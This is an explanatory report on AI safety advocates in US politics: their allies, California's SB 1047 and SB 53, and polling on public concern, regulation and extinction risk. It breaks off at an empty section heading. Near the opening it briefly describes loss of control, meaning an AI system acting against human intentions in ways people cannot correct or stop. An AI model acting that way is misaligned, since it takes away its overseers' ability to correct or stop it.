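# How rising public concern about AI affects the bargaining power of AI safety advocates

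## Who are the AI safety advocates, and whom are they allied with?

AI safety advocates are people and groups whose main aim is to prevent catastrophic harm from advanced AI. They worry most about large-scale misuse, such as help with building biological weapons, and about loss of control, meaning an AI system that acts against human intentions in ways people cannot correct or stop. Most of their proposals concern frontier AI, the most capable systems at a given time, which a handful of companies build. Safety advocates are few, but in American politics they now work beside much larger groups that want AI regulated to protect children, jobs, consumers, or the places where companies put data centres, the large computing sites on which AI runs. Public worry about AI gives this alliance more influence, but people in the field disagree about whether it also gives safety advocates more influence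 within the alliance.

### From expert advice to public campaigning

Safety advocacy began in a small circle of experts. Many came to it through effective altruism, a movement that studies how money and careers can do the most good. Justen recounts in *A guide to the AI tribes* that by 2019 the movement's leading thinkers ranked rogue AI as the most pressing threat to human existence this century. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a foundation which mainly spends the fortune of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, was at first very sceptical but later became a major funder. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) summarises an ethnography of the circle by Ahmed and colleagues, which found close-knit networks, shared jargon, heavy reliance on trust and reputation, and influence over policy disproportionate to the group's size.

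Safety advocates focused inward because, until about 2023, most of them thought a worldwide pause in AI development was unlikely, as Alexander (2026) recalls in *Against SURA*. They prepared for a race between companies and hoped the leading ones would take alignment (making AI systems pursue what people intend) seriously. On that view, a researcher inside a leading laboratory was more useful than a great many worried voters.

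So they took jobs in frontier companies, think tanks and government. Transformer, in *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, credits this "inside game" with several gains. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 included a transparency regime for AI. Britain's AI Security Institute hired staff from leading laboratories to evaluate models. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 took in testing and transparency requirements that safety advocates within regulatory bodies had championed. The gains proved fragile: President Trump rescinded Biden's order, and the EU moved to dilute and delay its act. (Transformer is a news outlet whose primary funder is Coefficient Giving, so it reports on this world from close by.)

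AI safety advocates also made enemies by working through elites. Ngo (2024), who worked at OpenAI at the time, argued in *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies* that the safety community sought influence to an unusual degree, and that outsiders reacted as people usually do to a bid for power, whatever its motives. He counted the rise of the accelerationists among these reactions. The people given this label, mostly by others, want AI developed quickly under light regulation.

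OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, showing the general public what AI could do. Alexander writes that safety advocates then rightly concluded that a pause was less far-fetched than they had thought. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a think tank, published an open letter asking all AI labs to stop training frontier systems for at least six months. PauseAI, a volunteer campaign with the same aim, began in the Netherlands two months later.

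Governments listened to AI safety advocates for a while and then lost interest. Whittlestone's *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren't interested* contrasts Britain's "AI Safety Summit" of November 2023 with the "AI Action Summit" that followed in Paris in early 2025, where the US vice president, JD Vance, said he had not come to talk about AI safety. PauseAI describes a member of the European Parliament who agreed with its case but told the group she could not act without public support. In August 2025, AI investors and executives launched Leading the Future, a network of super PACs with more than $100 million, which expert advice seemed too weak to counter. Super PACs are US political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates.

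Only part of the movement turned to the public. Staff of Social Change Lab, which studies protest movements, wrote in Waging Nonviolence (2025) that resistance to AI was still "disparate and localized". According to the 2026 essay *AI safety needs a different kind of movement*, almost no major safety organisation had done any coalition-building or activism. Until recently, PauseAI was the only exception its writer knew of.

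### California's SB 1047

Safety advocates and accelerationists first fought publicly over SB 1047, a California bill. Senator Scott Wiener introduced it in February 2024, and its sponsors included the Center for AI Safety Action Fund and the youth-led group Encode. *Comparative Global AI Regulation* (2024) explains that SB 1047 dealt with models whose training takes very large amounts of computing power, so it was narrower than the EU's act, which regulates AI across many sectors according to risk. The bill would have required developers to build in a way to shut such a model down completely, which became one of its most disputed clauses. It would also have required them to "take reasonable care" that their models did not pose unreasonable risks of causing or enabling "critical harms", as quoted in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025).

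Opponents included Meta, OpenAI and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. According to *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026), a guide to AI politics from the Higher Ground Institute, this camp believes that AI means abundance and that regulation entrenches the largest companies and helps China. Wiener narrowed the bill several times and gave companies longer to comply. The legislature passed it, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, objecting that it singled out models by size and cost instead of by how people would use them.

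Wiener returned in 2025 with SB 53, which the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #63* called a "weaker sequel", and Newsom signed it. The law requires frontier companies to publish their safety measures and protects employees who report dangers. A California State Assembly analysis lists its sponsors as Encode, the Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action, which has an economic agenda. The law lets companies decide how much safety is enough. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) gives the example of an imaginary company that complies by publishing a plan to do essentially nothing. Other states have also built on the model of published safety plans, which CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* treats as an emerging consensus. Illinois went further and required outside audits.

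### What the safety groups want

The groups disagree about how much to ask for. Some want requirements that companies can meet while they continue building AI, such as publishing a plan, reporting incidents and admitting auditors. Others want to stop work towards superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person. Gage places the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and its founder Eliezer Yudkowsky at the "shut it all down" end of the spectrum, and Coefficient Giving and the AI company Anthropic at the other. Safety advocates disagree most bitterly about Anthropic, which some consider hypocritical and others consider the best hope. ControlAI, a British group, campaigns against superintelligence mainly by approaching lawmakers, according to the Longterm Wiki, a reference site.

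| Group | What it asks for | Whom it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Americans for Responsible Innovation | Minimum safety standards for frontier companies, with outside verification | Congress and state legislators |
| Center for AI Safety Action Fund | Legal duties to prevent catastrophe; it is the lobbying arm of a research non-profit | Legislators |
| Encode | Safety disclosure, whistleblower protection and third-party audits, along with laws on deepfakes | State governments and Congress |
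| Secure AI Project | State laws on frontier AI, such as SB 53 | State legislators |
| Future of Life Institute | Human control of AI and a ban on superintelligence | The general public, unions, churches and media figures |
| MIRI | A halt to the development of superintelligence | Governments and the public |
| PauseAI | An international pause on frontier training until there is proof of safety | Volunteers and, through them, politicians |
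| ControlAI | Prevention of superintelligence | Lawmakers |
| Humans First | Government approval of the most powerful models before release; opposition to data centres | Conservatives and President Trump |

The Future of Life Institute and Humans First have gone furthest to reach people who have never thought about superintelligence. In February 2026, the institute began an advertising campaign worth up to $8 million. The institute's *FLI launches multimillion dollar nationwide AI regulation campaign* describes ads about manual work, pride and children.

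Staff of the Center for AI Safety incorporated Humans First in January 2026, and the center lent it money to start, according to Transformer's *The Jan 6 organizer getting conservatives riled up about AI*. The group opened in March as a nonpartisan body with a progressive wing run by Alexander McCoy, a progressive organiser, and a conservative wing run by Amy Kremer, a Tea Party veteran who helped organise the rally that preceded the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021. Within about a month, the group had declared itself purely conservative, with Kremer as chair. The progressive wing was to become a separate organisation, and McCoy left. Humans First then turned to data centres. At one of its protests in New Jersey, Transformer's reporter found that hardly anyone knew more about the group than its name.

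### The allies

A coalition is a set of groups with different aims that act together on a shared political demand. Safety advocates' allies are the members whose main concern is something other than catastrophic risk. Many of them signed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), including the teachers' and actors' unions, Public Citizen and the conservative Institute for Family Studies, alongside PauseAI and ControlAI. Its 33 principles range from keeping humans in charge to criminal liability for executives, according to the Future of Life Institute's announcement, *"This is What it Means to be Pro-Human" Declares Broad Coalition* (Hardin, 2026). A list that long includes something each signatory wants, and signing it required nobody to give anything up. What an ally wants in a statute is therefore a better guide than its signature to how it would behave in a negotiation.

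**Child-safety groups** want companies to owe young users a duty of care, and many also want age checks. Gage notes that digital-rights organisations such as the Electronic Frontier Foundation oppose these checks as an identity checkpoint for the whole internet. AI safety advocates also want to hold companies responsible, and, like child-safety groups, they depend on state law. Angela Paxton, a Republican state senator in Texas, told Woolf in *How MAGA learned to love AI safety* that a proposed federal ban on state AI rules would have undone protections for children that Texas had just passed. But rules about chatbots and minors don't address dangerous models that companies are still testing in-house.

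**Labour** has no single position on AI. Screenwriters and actors want consent and payment when companies train AI on their work. Teachers' unions fund the Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC hostile to the AI industry. The building trades want the construction jobs that data centres bring and oppose any moratorium on building them. Unions and safety advocates can agree that humans should stay in charge, but a model that passes every safety audit may still replace union members.

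**Consumer, civil-rights and democracy groups** want protection from discrimination, surveillance and corporate power. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, the National Employment Law Project and dozens of others signed a joint statement on the AI Now Institute's site. Some researchers close to these groups distrust safety advocates. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas trace how the 2023 pause letter exposed this dispute. Critics said the letter dwelt on speculative risks and passed over harms the industry was already causing. *Whose Safety?* (2026) goes further and, drawing on Gebru and Torres, ties the safety movement's intellectual roots to eugenics. The two camps also compete for regulators' limited attention.

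**Religious and populist conservatives** object to a small, unaccountable elite and to what AI does to families and towns. The American Conservative's *How AI Is Splitting the Right* finds their proposals sometimes vague, especially on jobs, but centred on constraints such as limits on minors' access to chatbots and on data-centre construction. They seemed to move much closer to safety advocates in May 2026, when more than 60 Trump allies, including the broadcaster Steve Bannon, signed a letter asking the president to require approval of potentially dangerous frontier systems before deployment (Axios, *60+ MAGA allies tell Trump to vet AI before release*, 2026). This goes further than anything in SB 53. However, Humans First organised the letter, so it is poor evidence that conservatives arrived at the demand unprompted.

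**The populist left** thinks the main problem with AI is who controls it. In Gage's account, these groups treat job loss and deepfakes both as real grievances and as a way to raise larger demands about wealth and power, including a moratorium on data centres and a "token tax" on AI output. Ekō's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), a petition built on the declaration, opens by discussing billionaires. Populists and safety advocates both want binding rules on AI companies, but a change of owner would do little to address the fear that humans will lose control of AI. The two groups are also divided over money. Populists want to make it politically damaging to accept AI-industry money, while Anthropic has given $40 million to the main political network on the safety side.

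**Opponents of data centres** are more numerous than people campaigning about extinction. Over 800 community groups in 49 states are organising against local projects, according to *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*. The essay on missing activism reports that, when last checked, only a little over 1,000 people had committed to a march on Washington about extinction. The local groups are concerned about water, land and electricity bills, and they want building halted. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, granted a one-year pause, while a state senator, Kristen Gonzalez, had sought three years, as Axios reported in *AI scrambles the political map* (2026). Frontier training needs data centres, so delay might suit safety advocates. But a company can build elsewhere or pay for its own power, which may satisfy the neighbours. Some safety advocates also think the complaints about water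 are factually wrong.

All these allies have some reason to oppose preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. Congress has passed little on AI, so most of what each group has won, or hopes to win, is at the state level. Encode says it built and still runs the coalition against preemption. The coalition's best-known success is the Senate's 99–1 vote in July 2025 to strip a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge* (Sanders and Schneier, 2026) describes how President Trump instead ordered his administration that December to sue states that regulate AI and to withhold funds from them.

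### Bargaining power, concern and salience

Bargaining power here means a group's ability to add its own demands to the coalition's and keep them there when lawmakers make a deal. It has several sources, and safety advocates have more of some than of others.

Votes are the plainest source of bargaining power. In October 2026, Guardrails Action warned politicians of "active, mobilized opposition" if they did not commit to safety regulation, as Gold (2026) reported in *Progressive groups lay out AI demands for candidates*. This threat works only if enough voters would carry it out, and safety advocates have few voters of their own. Money can partly make up for this. Coefficient Giving had given the Center for AI Safety more than $10.5 million by early 2024. Other groups in the movement have much less, and PauseAI puts its whole budget since 2023 at $600,000.

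Safety advocates' oldest asset is their expertise. A legislator who wants a law on frontier AI needs someone who knows which models it should cover and what an auditor would look for, and the answers change fast. Leicht writes in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* that a threshold of 10^25 FLOP (a count of the arithmetic operations used in training) would be basically unworkable now, and that a small group of specialists can revise a policy request like this far more easily than a popular movement can.

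Advocacy groups can easily lose credibility because of the people associated with them. The Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* (2026) reports that some Trump allies called Humans First "astroturf", a moneyed campaign posing as a grassroots one, because of its ties to effective altruism. Kremer rejects the charge, but people close to the administration told Axios that the group had no influence in the White House. From the left, Spitfire News questioned the group's association with conservatives such as Senator Marsha Blackburn. In 2026, PauseAI had to condemn the suspect in an attack on the home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. He had reportedly posted 34 messages on the group's public chat server, as Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* recounts.

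The last source of bargaining power is the ability to walk away, which depends on what a group would lose without a deal and whether the others can make one without that group. Suppose Congress offered strong federal protection for children in exchange for preempting all state laws on frontier AI. Child-safety groups might accept. Safety advocates could refuse, because they would lose SB 53 and the laws modelled on it. But their refusal would matter only if the bill needed their support to pass or their opposition could defeat it.

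In that example, the coalition is powerful enough to force Congress and the industry to offer something, but one of its members ends up worse off than before. A coalition can therefore gain power against industry while a member loses power within the coalition. Defeating a moratorium requires only power against industry, because the members just have to agree that they oppose it. Power within the coalition matters when they write a federal law, because they then have to decide whose demands to include.

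Two other measures of public opinion matter here, and people often confuse them. Concern is how worried people say they are about AI in polls. Salience is how much weight they give the issue when they judge politicians or vote. Someone may tell a pollster that AI alarms them and then choose a candidate based on the cost of living. News coverage can make the two hard to tell apart. In September 2026 an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned over the risk of human extinction, and Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #81*, reported that AI risk had soared in "public salience". They were describing a surge of attention, which may or may not last until people vote. It also matters which AI issues influence votes. If voters punish politicians over electricity bills, a legislator worried about re-election has reason to consult the data-centre groups before the safety advocates.

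## Has public concern about AI grown, and does the public want regulation?

Concern is easier to track than salience because several pollsters have each asked Americans the same question about AI year after year. In every series, more people are negative about AI than positive. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compared five recent surveys for the research site Our World in Data and found the same result in all five, although the size of the gap varied with the wording. The polls agree less on when opinion worsened and whether it is still worsening.

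### How concern has changed since 2021

The longest series comes from Pew Research Center, a non-partisan research organisation. Pew asks whether "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" makes people feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. The figures in Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026) show a single jump. In December 2022, just after OpenAI released ChatGPT, 38% were more concerned than excited, about the same as a year earlier. By August 2023, 52% were. The share has stayed between 50% and 52% ever since, and it was 52% again in June 2026, when Pew surveyed 3,488 adults. (Pew described AI at greater length in its first question, in 2021, so that reading is slightly less comparable.)

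The national figure has stayed level partly because age groups moved in opposite directions. According to Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026), the share of adults under 30 who were more concerned than excited rose from 42% in 2023 to 55% in 2026. Among people aged 50 to 64 it fell from 59% to 47%.

YouGov, which polls volunteers from its online panel, asks whether "the effects of artificial intelligence (AI) on society" will be positive or negative. The jump came later in its polls. YouGov (2025) found that 34% expected negative effects in December 2024, 40% in March 2025, 41% in April and 47% at the end of June, when it surveyed 1,112 adult citizens. The rise then stopped, and YouGov (2026) found that 46% of the 1,099 people it surveyed between 31 March and 2 April 2026 expected negative effects.

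Quinnipiac University asks adults whether AI will do more harm than good in their "day-to-day lives". In March 2026, 55% expected more harm, which Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reports was 11 points higher than in April 2025. In September, 53% expected more harm and 34% expected more good, according to Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

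Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), based on polling with Bentley University, found that the share of Americans who thought AI did more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then rose to 39% in 2026. Campaigners can therefore report an eight-point rise since 2025, but no rise since 2023.

The best check on recent change is *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), for which the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center interviewed almost the same group of about 1,300 adults twice, in February and March 2026 and again in June and July. The share who expected AI to have a negative impact on the United States over the next ten years fell from 42% to 39%, a change small enough to be chance.

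| Pollster | Share of Americans who... | Readings | Recent direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | feel more concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 37% (Nov 2021), 38% (Dec 2022), 52% (Aug 2023), 51% (Aug 2024), 50% (June 2025), 52% (June 2026) | Level since 2023 |
| Gallup | think AI does more harm than good | 40% (2023), 31% (2025), 39% (2026) | Up in the past year, after a fall |
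| YouGov | expect negative effects on society | 34% (Dec 2024), 40% (Mar 2025), 41% (Apr 2025), 47% (June 2025), 46% (Apr 2026) | Level since June 2025 |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | expect more harm than good in their day-to-day lives | 44% (Apr 2025), 55% (Mar 2026), 53% (Sept 2026) | Level since March 2026 |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | expect a negative impact on the US over ten years | 42% (Feb–Mar 2026), 39% (June–July 2026) | No significant change |

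Pew's figure did not change in 2025, while YouGov's rose by 13 points. The questions differ enough that both results could be right. Pew records which way people lean but not how strongly, so someone who was uneasy in 2023 and is furious now would give the same answer both times. There is some evidence that feelings have grown stronger. In Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* (2026), the share who said they were angry about AI rose from 19% in late 2024 to 30% in August 2026. People are also more pessimistic about AI's effect on society than on their own lives. In YouGov's 2026 poll, 46% expected a negative effect on society and 28% expected one on their own lives.

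The warnings of September 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, had little visible effect on these series. Quinnipiac's figure at the end of that month was two points lower than in March. But YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reported a rapid change from a poll taken on 18–21 September. Perhaps the warnings made people see the risks as more serious without changing what they expect from AI in their own lives.

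### Speed and trust

Nearly two-thirds of Americans think AI is moving too fast. In Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), 63% of 5,119 adults surveyed in February said so, and only 2% thought it was moving too slowly. AP-NORC, a polling partnership between the Associated Press and a research institute at the University of Chicago, interviewed 2,140 adults on 24–28 September. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% of them held that view, another sign that the September warnings did not change opinion much.

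People who think AI is moving too fast disagree about what to do. Quinnipiac offered four options for what American AI companies should do, and 47% wanted them to slow down. Another 30% wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, which is close to what PauseAI asks for. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) similarly concluded in the same month that Americans want to slow AI down but not stop it.

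Few people trust AI companies, but this distrust is not new. Quinnipiac found that 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, including 45% who had none. Pew found that 59% lacked confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly in 2026, the same as in 2024. Gallup found that trust in businesses that use AI fell from 31% in 2025 to 27% in 2026, which was still higher than in 2023 or 2024. Gallup's *SCSP American Priorities for AI* (2026) found that trust in the technology itself was low and "largely unchanged" over the past year.

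In Pew's February survey, 67% of Americans had little or no confidence that the government could regulate AI effectively, up from 62% in 2024. So a large part of the public must want more regulation while doubting that the government can do it well.

In two polls, more Americans chose independent experts than government or AI companies to oversee AI. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked people to pick the three bodies they most trusted to regulate AI. Independent experts came first with 48%, ahead of a new federal agency with 33% and AI companies with 21%. Vigers and Lall's *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* reports that when Gallup asked in 2025 who should test AI systems before release, 72% chose independent experts, 48% the government and 37% the companies. These answers are consistent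 with the outside audits that Encode and Americans for Responsible Innovation want, although few respondents probably had a particular auditor in mind.

### Support for regulation

Most Americans want more regulation of AI, and the majority has probably grown a little. Navigator found that 66% wanted more in October 2026, up from 60% in December 2025, while 12% wanted less. Navigator Research's *Views of AI and data centers* says the organization polls registered voters online, with a margin of error of about three points. Chance alone is therefore unlikely to explain the six-point rise. Annenberg found a smaller rise that was not statistically significant. The share who said the government had done too little to regulate AI went from 65% in early 2026 to 68% by the summer.

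Support is even higher for safety rules in particular. In Gallup's 2025 survey, 80% wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that slowed AI development, while 9% wanted AI developed as fast as possible even if that meant fewer rules. In a September 2026 Quinnipiac poll, 86% supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", and 9% opposed it.

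AP-NORC asked adults how important various goals should be in the government's approach to AI. About eight in ten said it was "extremely" or "very" important to keep AI under human control, and about as many said so about protecting workers. Respondents distinguished between the goals. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports that only about half gave the same weight to promoting innovation, and slightly fewer to competing with China.

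Majorities in both parties support regulation, but the distance between the parties depends on what pollsters ask.

| Statement | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| The government has done too little to regulate AI (Annenberg Public Policy Center, mid-2026) | 80% | 58% |
| AI is developing too quickly (Labow, Sept 2026) | 76% | 54% |
| AI needs more regulation (Navigator Research, Oct 2026) | 74% | 61% |
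| Keep safety and security rules even if AI develops more slowly (Vigers and Lall, 2025) | 88% | 79% |

The two widest partisan gaps come from questions about current conditions, under a Republican president. Pew's figures suggest that people's answers depend partly on which party holds the presidency. In 2024, when Joe Biden was president, 70% of Republicans and 54% of Democrats lacked confidence in the government to regulate AI. By 2026, the share had fallen to 61% among Republicans and risen to 74% among Democrats. Some of the Democratic demand for regulation therefore probably reflects displeasure with the Trump administration and might shrink under a Democratic one.

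Something similar may happen in Germany. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli, 2025) analysed a telephone survey of 1,506 people from June 2023 and found that support for legal rules on AI depended strongly on people's political alignment and on whether they thought existing policy was adequate.

### Why high numbers can mislead

Almost everyone agrees when polls ask in broad terms whether AI should have rules. In Gallup's 2025 survey, 97% said that AI safety and security should be subject to rules, though Vigers and Lall point out that Gallup did not ask which rules people wanted. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 91% thought it important for the United States to establish guardrails. A person who wants the government to license every frontier model could agree with both statements, and so could a person who wants a weak federal law that overrides SB 53.

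Campaigners can fill that gap with their own demands. Public Citizen (2026), the consumer group that signed the Pro-Human declaration, cited Gallup's 97% in a memo arguing that voters want a "crackdown against Big Tech companies generally and AI specifically". A safety group could use the same number to argue for third-party audits. The whole coalition can use the figure against the industry, but not to decide which member's proposal should come first.

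Pollsters often mention a policy's downside to make it harder to agree with, which works only if respondents see it as a downside. Gallup and Quinnipiac both told respondents that safety rules might slow AI down, but nearly two-thirds of Americans think AI is moving too fast and would see a slowdown as a benefit.

Questions about other trade-offs are a better test of support for regulation. Rutgers asked people to choose between strict regulation because of AI's risks and minimal regulation to promote innovation, and they favored strict regulation by 59% to 25%. That is a clear lead, but much smaller than 86% to 9%. When the polling firm Change Research asked 2,702 registered voters about losing the American lead in AI to China, a majority still preferred stricter rules (Swartz, 2026, *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*).

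The answers offered also affect the results. In March 2026, YouGov (2026) let people say that AI's effects on society would be equally positive and negative. 27% chose that answer, 47% expected negative effects and 16% expected positive ones. A few weeks later, the main YouGov series offered "neither positive nor negative" as the middle answer, and 46% were negative and 31% positive. The change of wording nearly doubled the positive share but barely changed the negative share, so optimism about AI seems more sensitive to wording than pessimism. But pessimism can also shift with the question. When YouGov (2025) asked people in August 2025 to weigh AI's benefits for society against its drawbacks, 36% said the drawbacks were greater, whereas 47% had expected AI's effects to be negative seven weeks earlier.

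The average can hold steady even when individuals haven't made up their minds. Annenberg compared the same people's answers about the expected impact of AI four months apart. The correlation between their first and second answers was 0.64, where 1 would mean that everyone had kept the same position relative to everyone else. Quite a few people had changed their answers, but the changes mostly cancelled out.

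### What people choose when they have to choose

The AI Policy Institute, a think tank that favours safety regulation, tried to keep respondents from agreeing too easily. For *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), it surveyed 1,007 likely voters in June 2026 and made them choose between pairs of policies, usually showing them the strongest objection to each.

Respondents preferred mandatory safety standards for the most advanced models to no regulation by 78% to 8%. They also preferred the standards to a ban on systems more powerful than today's, by 66% to 21%, but preferred that ban to no regulation by 63% to 17%. Support for federal oversight ranged from 59% to 78% across eight ways of asking about it.

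These numbers warrant caution for two reasons. The institute has an interest in the outcome, although it published the full wording of its questions. It also used opt-in panels, whose members volunteer to take surveys. Pew and Annenberg instead invite people at random, which makes their samples less likely to differ from the public in ways that weighting cannot fix. The difference shows up in the figures on age. The institute found concern among 41% of voters aged 18 to 34 and 73% of those 65 and over. Pew, asking all adults a similar question in the same month, found it among 55% of people under 30 and 59% of the oldest group. The institute's subgroup results are therefore weaker evidence than its large overall margins.

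Its survey is still the best example of why a single figure is a poor measure of support for a halt. When respondents were offered no alternative, 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control over it. Only 21% chose a ban lasting until research proved more powerful systems safe when they could choose mandatory standards instead. Quinnipiac, which included slower development among its options, found 30% support for stopping development, much closer to the lower figure.

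PauseAI can honestly quote the 82% and an industry lobbyist the 21%, but the lower figures are the better guide to what voters would back. A legislator deciding between a law like SB 53 and a pause faces the same choice as the respondents who were offered both options. The lower figures don't show that people are indifferent to loss of control, because the standards in the question included guardrails against AI evading human control, and people who chose them may have thought these would be enough.

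Opinion is less settled on preemption, the cause that unites the coalition. In YouGov's 2026 poll, 31% supported the federal government blocking states from passing their own AI laws, 40% opposed it and 30% were not sure. When the AI Policy Institute offered more detailed options, only 16% would bar states from regulating AI, 50% would let them regulate it until Congress passes federal legislation, and 20% would let them regulate it indefinitely.

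The institute adds the last two groups and reports that 70% want states to keep some authority. One could just as well add the first two and report that 66% would let a federal law replace the states' laws. Similarly, in Annenberg's spring survey, 52% wanted the federal government to take the lead on regulating AI and 15% wanted the states to. The public seems to oppose a moratorium that puts nothing in place of state laws, like the one the Senate removed in July 2025, but it may not object to preemption as part of a serious federal bill.

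Conjoint experiments can measure trade-offs more precisely. Researchers show people pairs of invented proposals with randomly varied features and estimate how much each feature affects the choice. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg, 2026) reports one conducted in December 2025 with 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States. Each proposal put either safety or innovation first, gave authority to either governments or technology companies, and applied either nationally or internationally.

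Safety mattered most to respondents, who were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal if it put safety ahead of innovation. This means they chose such proposals roughly 56% of the time and the rival proposals 44%. Government authority and international rules had only about a quarter as much effect. These figures are not comparable with Gallup's 80%, because each is an average over proposals that also differed in other ways, and many people who prefer safety will have picked a proposal for another reason. But they do show that people still prefer safety when they have other things to consider, and have only a weak preference about who regulates. In questions about AI in the workplace, respondents had no clear preference between government and company authority.

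Left–right ideology made no difference to these choices. People who saw AI as risky, unpredictable or likely to affect them personally cared more about safety, so rising concern could strengthen the preference for it. Respondents with high incomes, university education and professional jobs put less weight on safety. But the proposals were abstract. They did not include possible downsides of safety, such as more expensive products or later medical advances. They covered AI in workplaces, policing and warfare, but not how a government should control the training of frontier models.

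### Britain and other countries

British public opinion is similar to American opinion. Opinium surveyed 2,000 UK adults for King's College London in April 2026, and 66% wanted close regulation of AI companies even if it slowed development (*Public have more fear than hope on AI and future of work*, 2026). Only 24% agreed that AI was positive for humanity, while 39% disagreed. On several questions, between a quarter and a third of people neither agreed nor disagreed, which the university takes as a sign that opinion is "highly unsettled".

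Even the researchers at King's read the results differently. Elena Simperl, who directs its AI institute, thinks the public is asking companies and researchers to "do it better" rather than for AI to slow down. Bobby Duffy, who directs its Policy Institute, sees a public instinct to "move more carefully".

The King's survey was the first of a planned series, so it cannot show a trend. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* reported that worry had grown after a series of warnings about AI's risks. *New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies* (Hale, 2026) reported that about three in five Britons said they were not fans of the AI giants.

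Half of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI in 2025. Faverio and Kikuchi (2026) note in *Key findings about how Americans view artificial intelligence* that concern was lower in many of the 24 other countries in Pew's research. Support for regulation is more widespread. Lundgren and Tallberg found strong support in all seven of their countries, with the highest levels in China, Britain and the United States and the lowest in India and South Africa.

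But people in different countries want different things from regulation. The preference for safety over innovation was strongest in Britain, Germany and the United States, modest in India, and too small in China to be statistically significant. Brazilians slightly preferred to let technology companies regulate themselves. Respondents in five of the seven countries favoured international rules over national ones. The exceptions were China, where people preferred national rules, and the United States, where they had no clear preference, and both countries would have to agree to an international pause on frontier training.

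## Which AI risks worry people most?

Americans worry most that AI will spread deepfakes, invade their privacy and manipulate them, and a majority also expect it to destroy jobs. Fewer worry that it will cause human extinction. That concern fell after 2023 but has since recovered, so the recent growth in worry extends to the risks that safety advocates care about most. The share of people who fear extinction is uncertain, because poll results range from 9% to 73% depending on the question.

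### Concern about extinction since 2023

The best evidence of change comes from YouGov, which has repeatedly asked since April 2023 how concerned people are, if at all, that AI "will cause the end of the human race on Earth". In the first poll, *How concerned, if at all, are you...* (2023), YouGov surveyed 20,810 US adults soon after the Future of Life Institute published its letter calling for a pause, and 46% were very or somewhat concerned. That share fell to 36% in a survey that ended in early December 2024, according to the trade publication MarketingProfs, then rose to 45% by April 2026.

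| Date | Very or somewhat concerned that AI will end the human race | Source |
|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | 46% | YouGov |
| November 2023 | 43% | YouGov |
| December 2024 | 36% | MarketingProfs |
| March 2025 | 37% | YouGov |
| June 2025 | 43% | YouGov |
| April 2026 | 45% | YouGov |

The more recent polls have a margin of error of about four points. Chance can't easily explain the ten-point fall or the nine-point recovery, though it could explain the small change since June 2025. In April 2026, fear of extinction had risen fast since December 2024 but was no higher than in April 2023, so the trend depends on the starting date, as it does in Gallup's series on harm and good.

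The share of people who are very concerned has hardly changed. It was 19% in April 2023, 16% in June 2025 and 18% in April 2026. The share who were not sure rose from 13% to 18% over the three years. In December 2024, concern was higher, at 49%, among people who said they knew a great deal about AI, which suggests that the dip did not happen because people got used to chatbots.

By September 2026, liberals had become more worried than conservatives about AI causing human extinction. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reported that 61% of liberals were concerned, up from 42% in 2023, while the share of conservatives was almost unchanged, at 44% compared with 45%. If liberals are about a quarter of adults, their shift alone would add nearly five points to the national figure. National concern had therefore probably passed its 2023 level, unless moderates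 had become less worried.

The political divide seems to be recent. In October 2025, Clearer Thinking, a website that publishes psychological research, asked Americans about 16 worries over AI and found that political alignment had no significant effect on how concerned they were overall, according to the technical report by Travis M. Eleven months later, YouGov found that 53% of Democrats considered AI's risks very serious, compared with 29% of Republicans. Democrats' displeasure with the Trump administration may explain part of this gap, as it probably does for their demand for regulation. The people who have become more afraid of extinction are mostly Democrats, so their worry puts less pressure on the administration.

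### Why polls on extinction disagree

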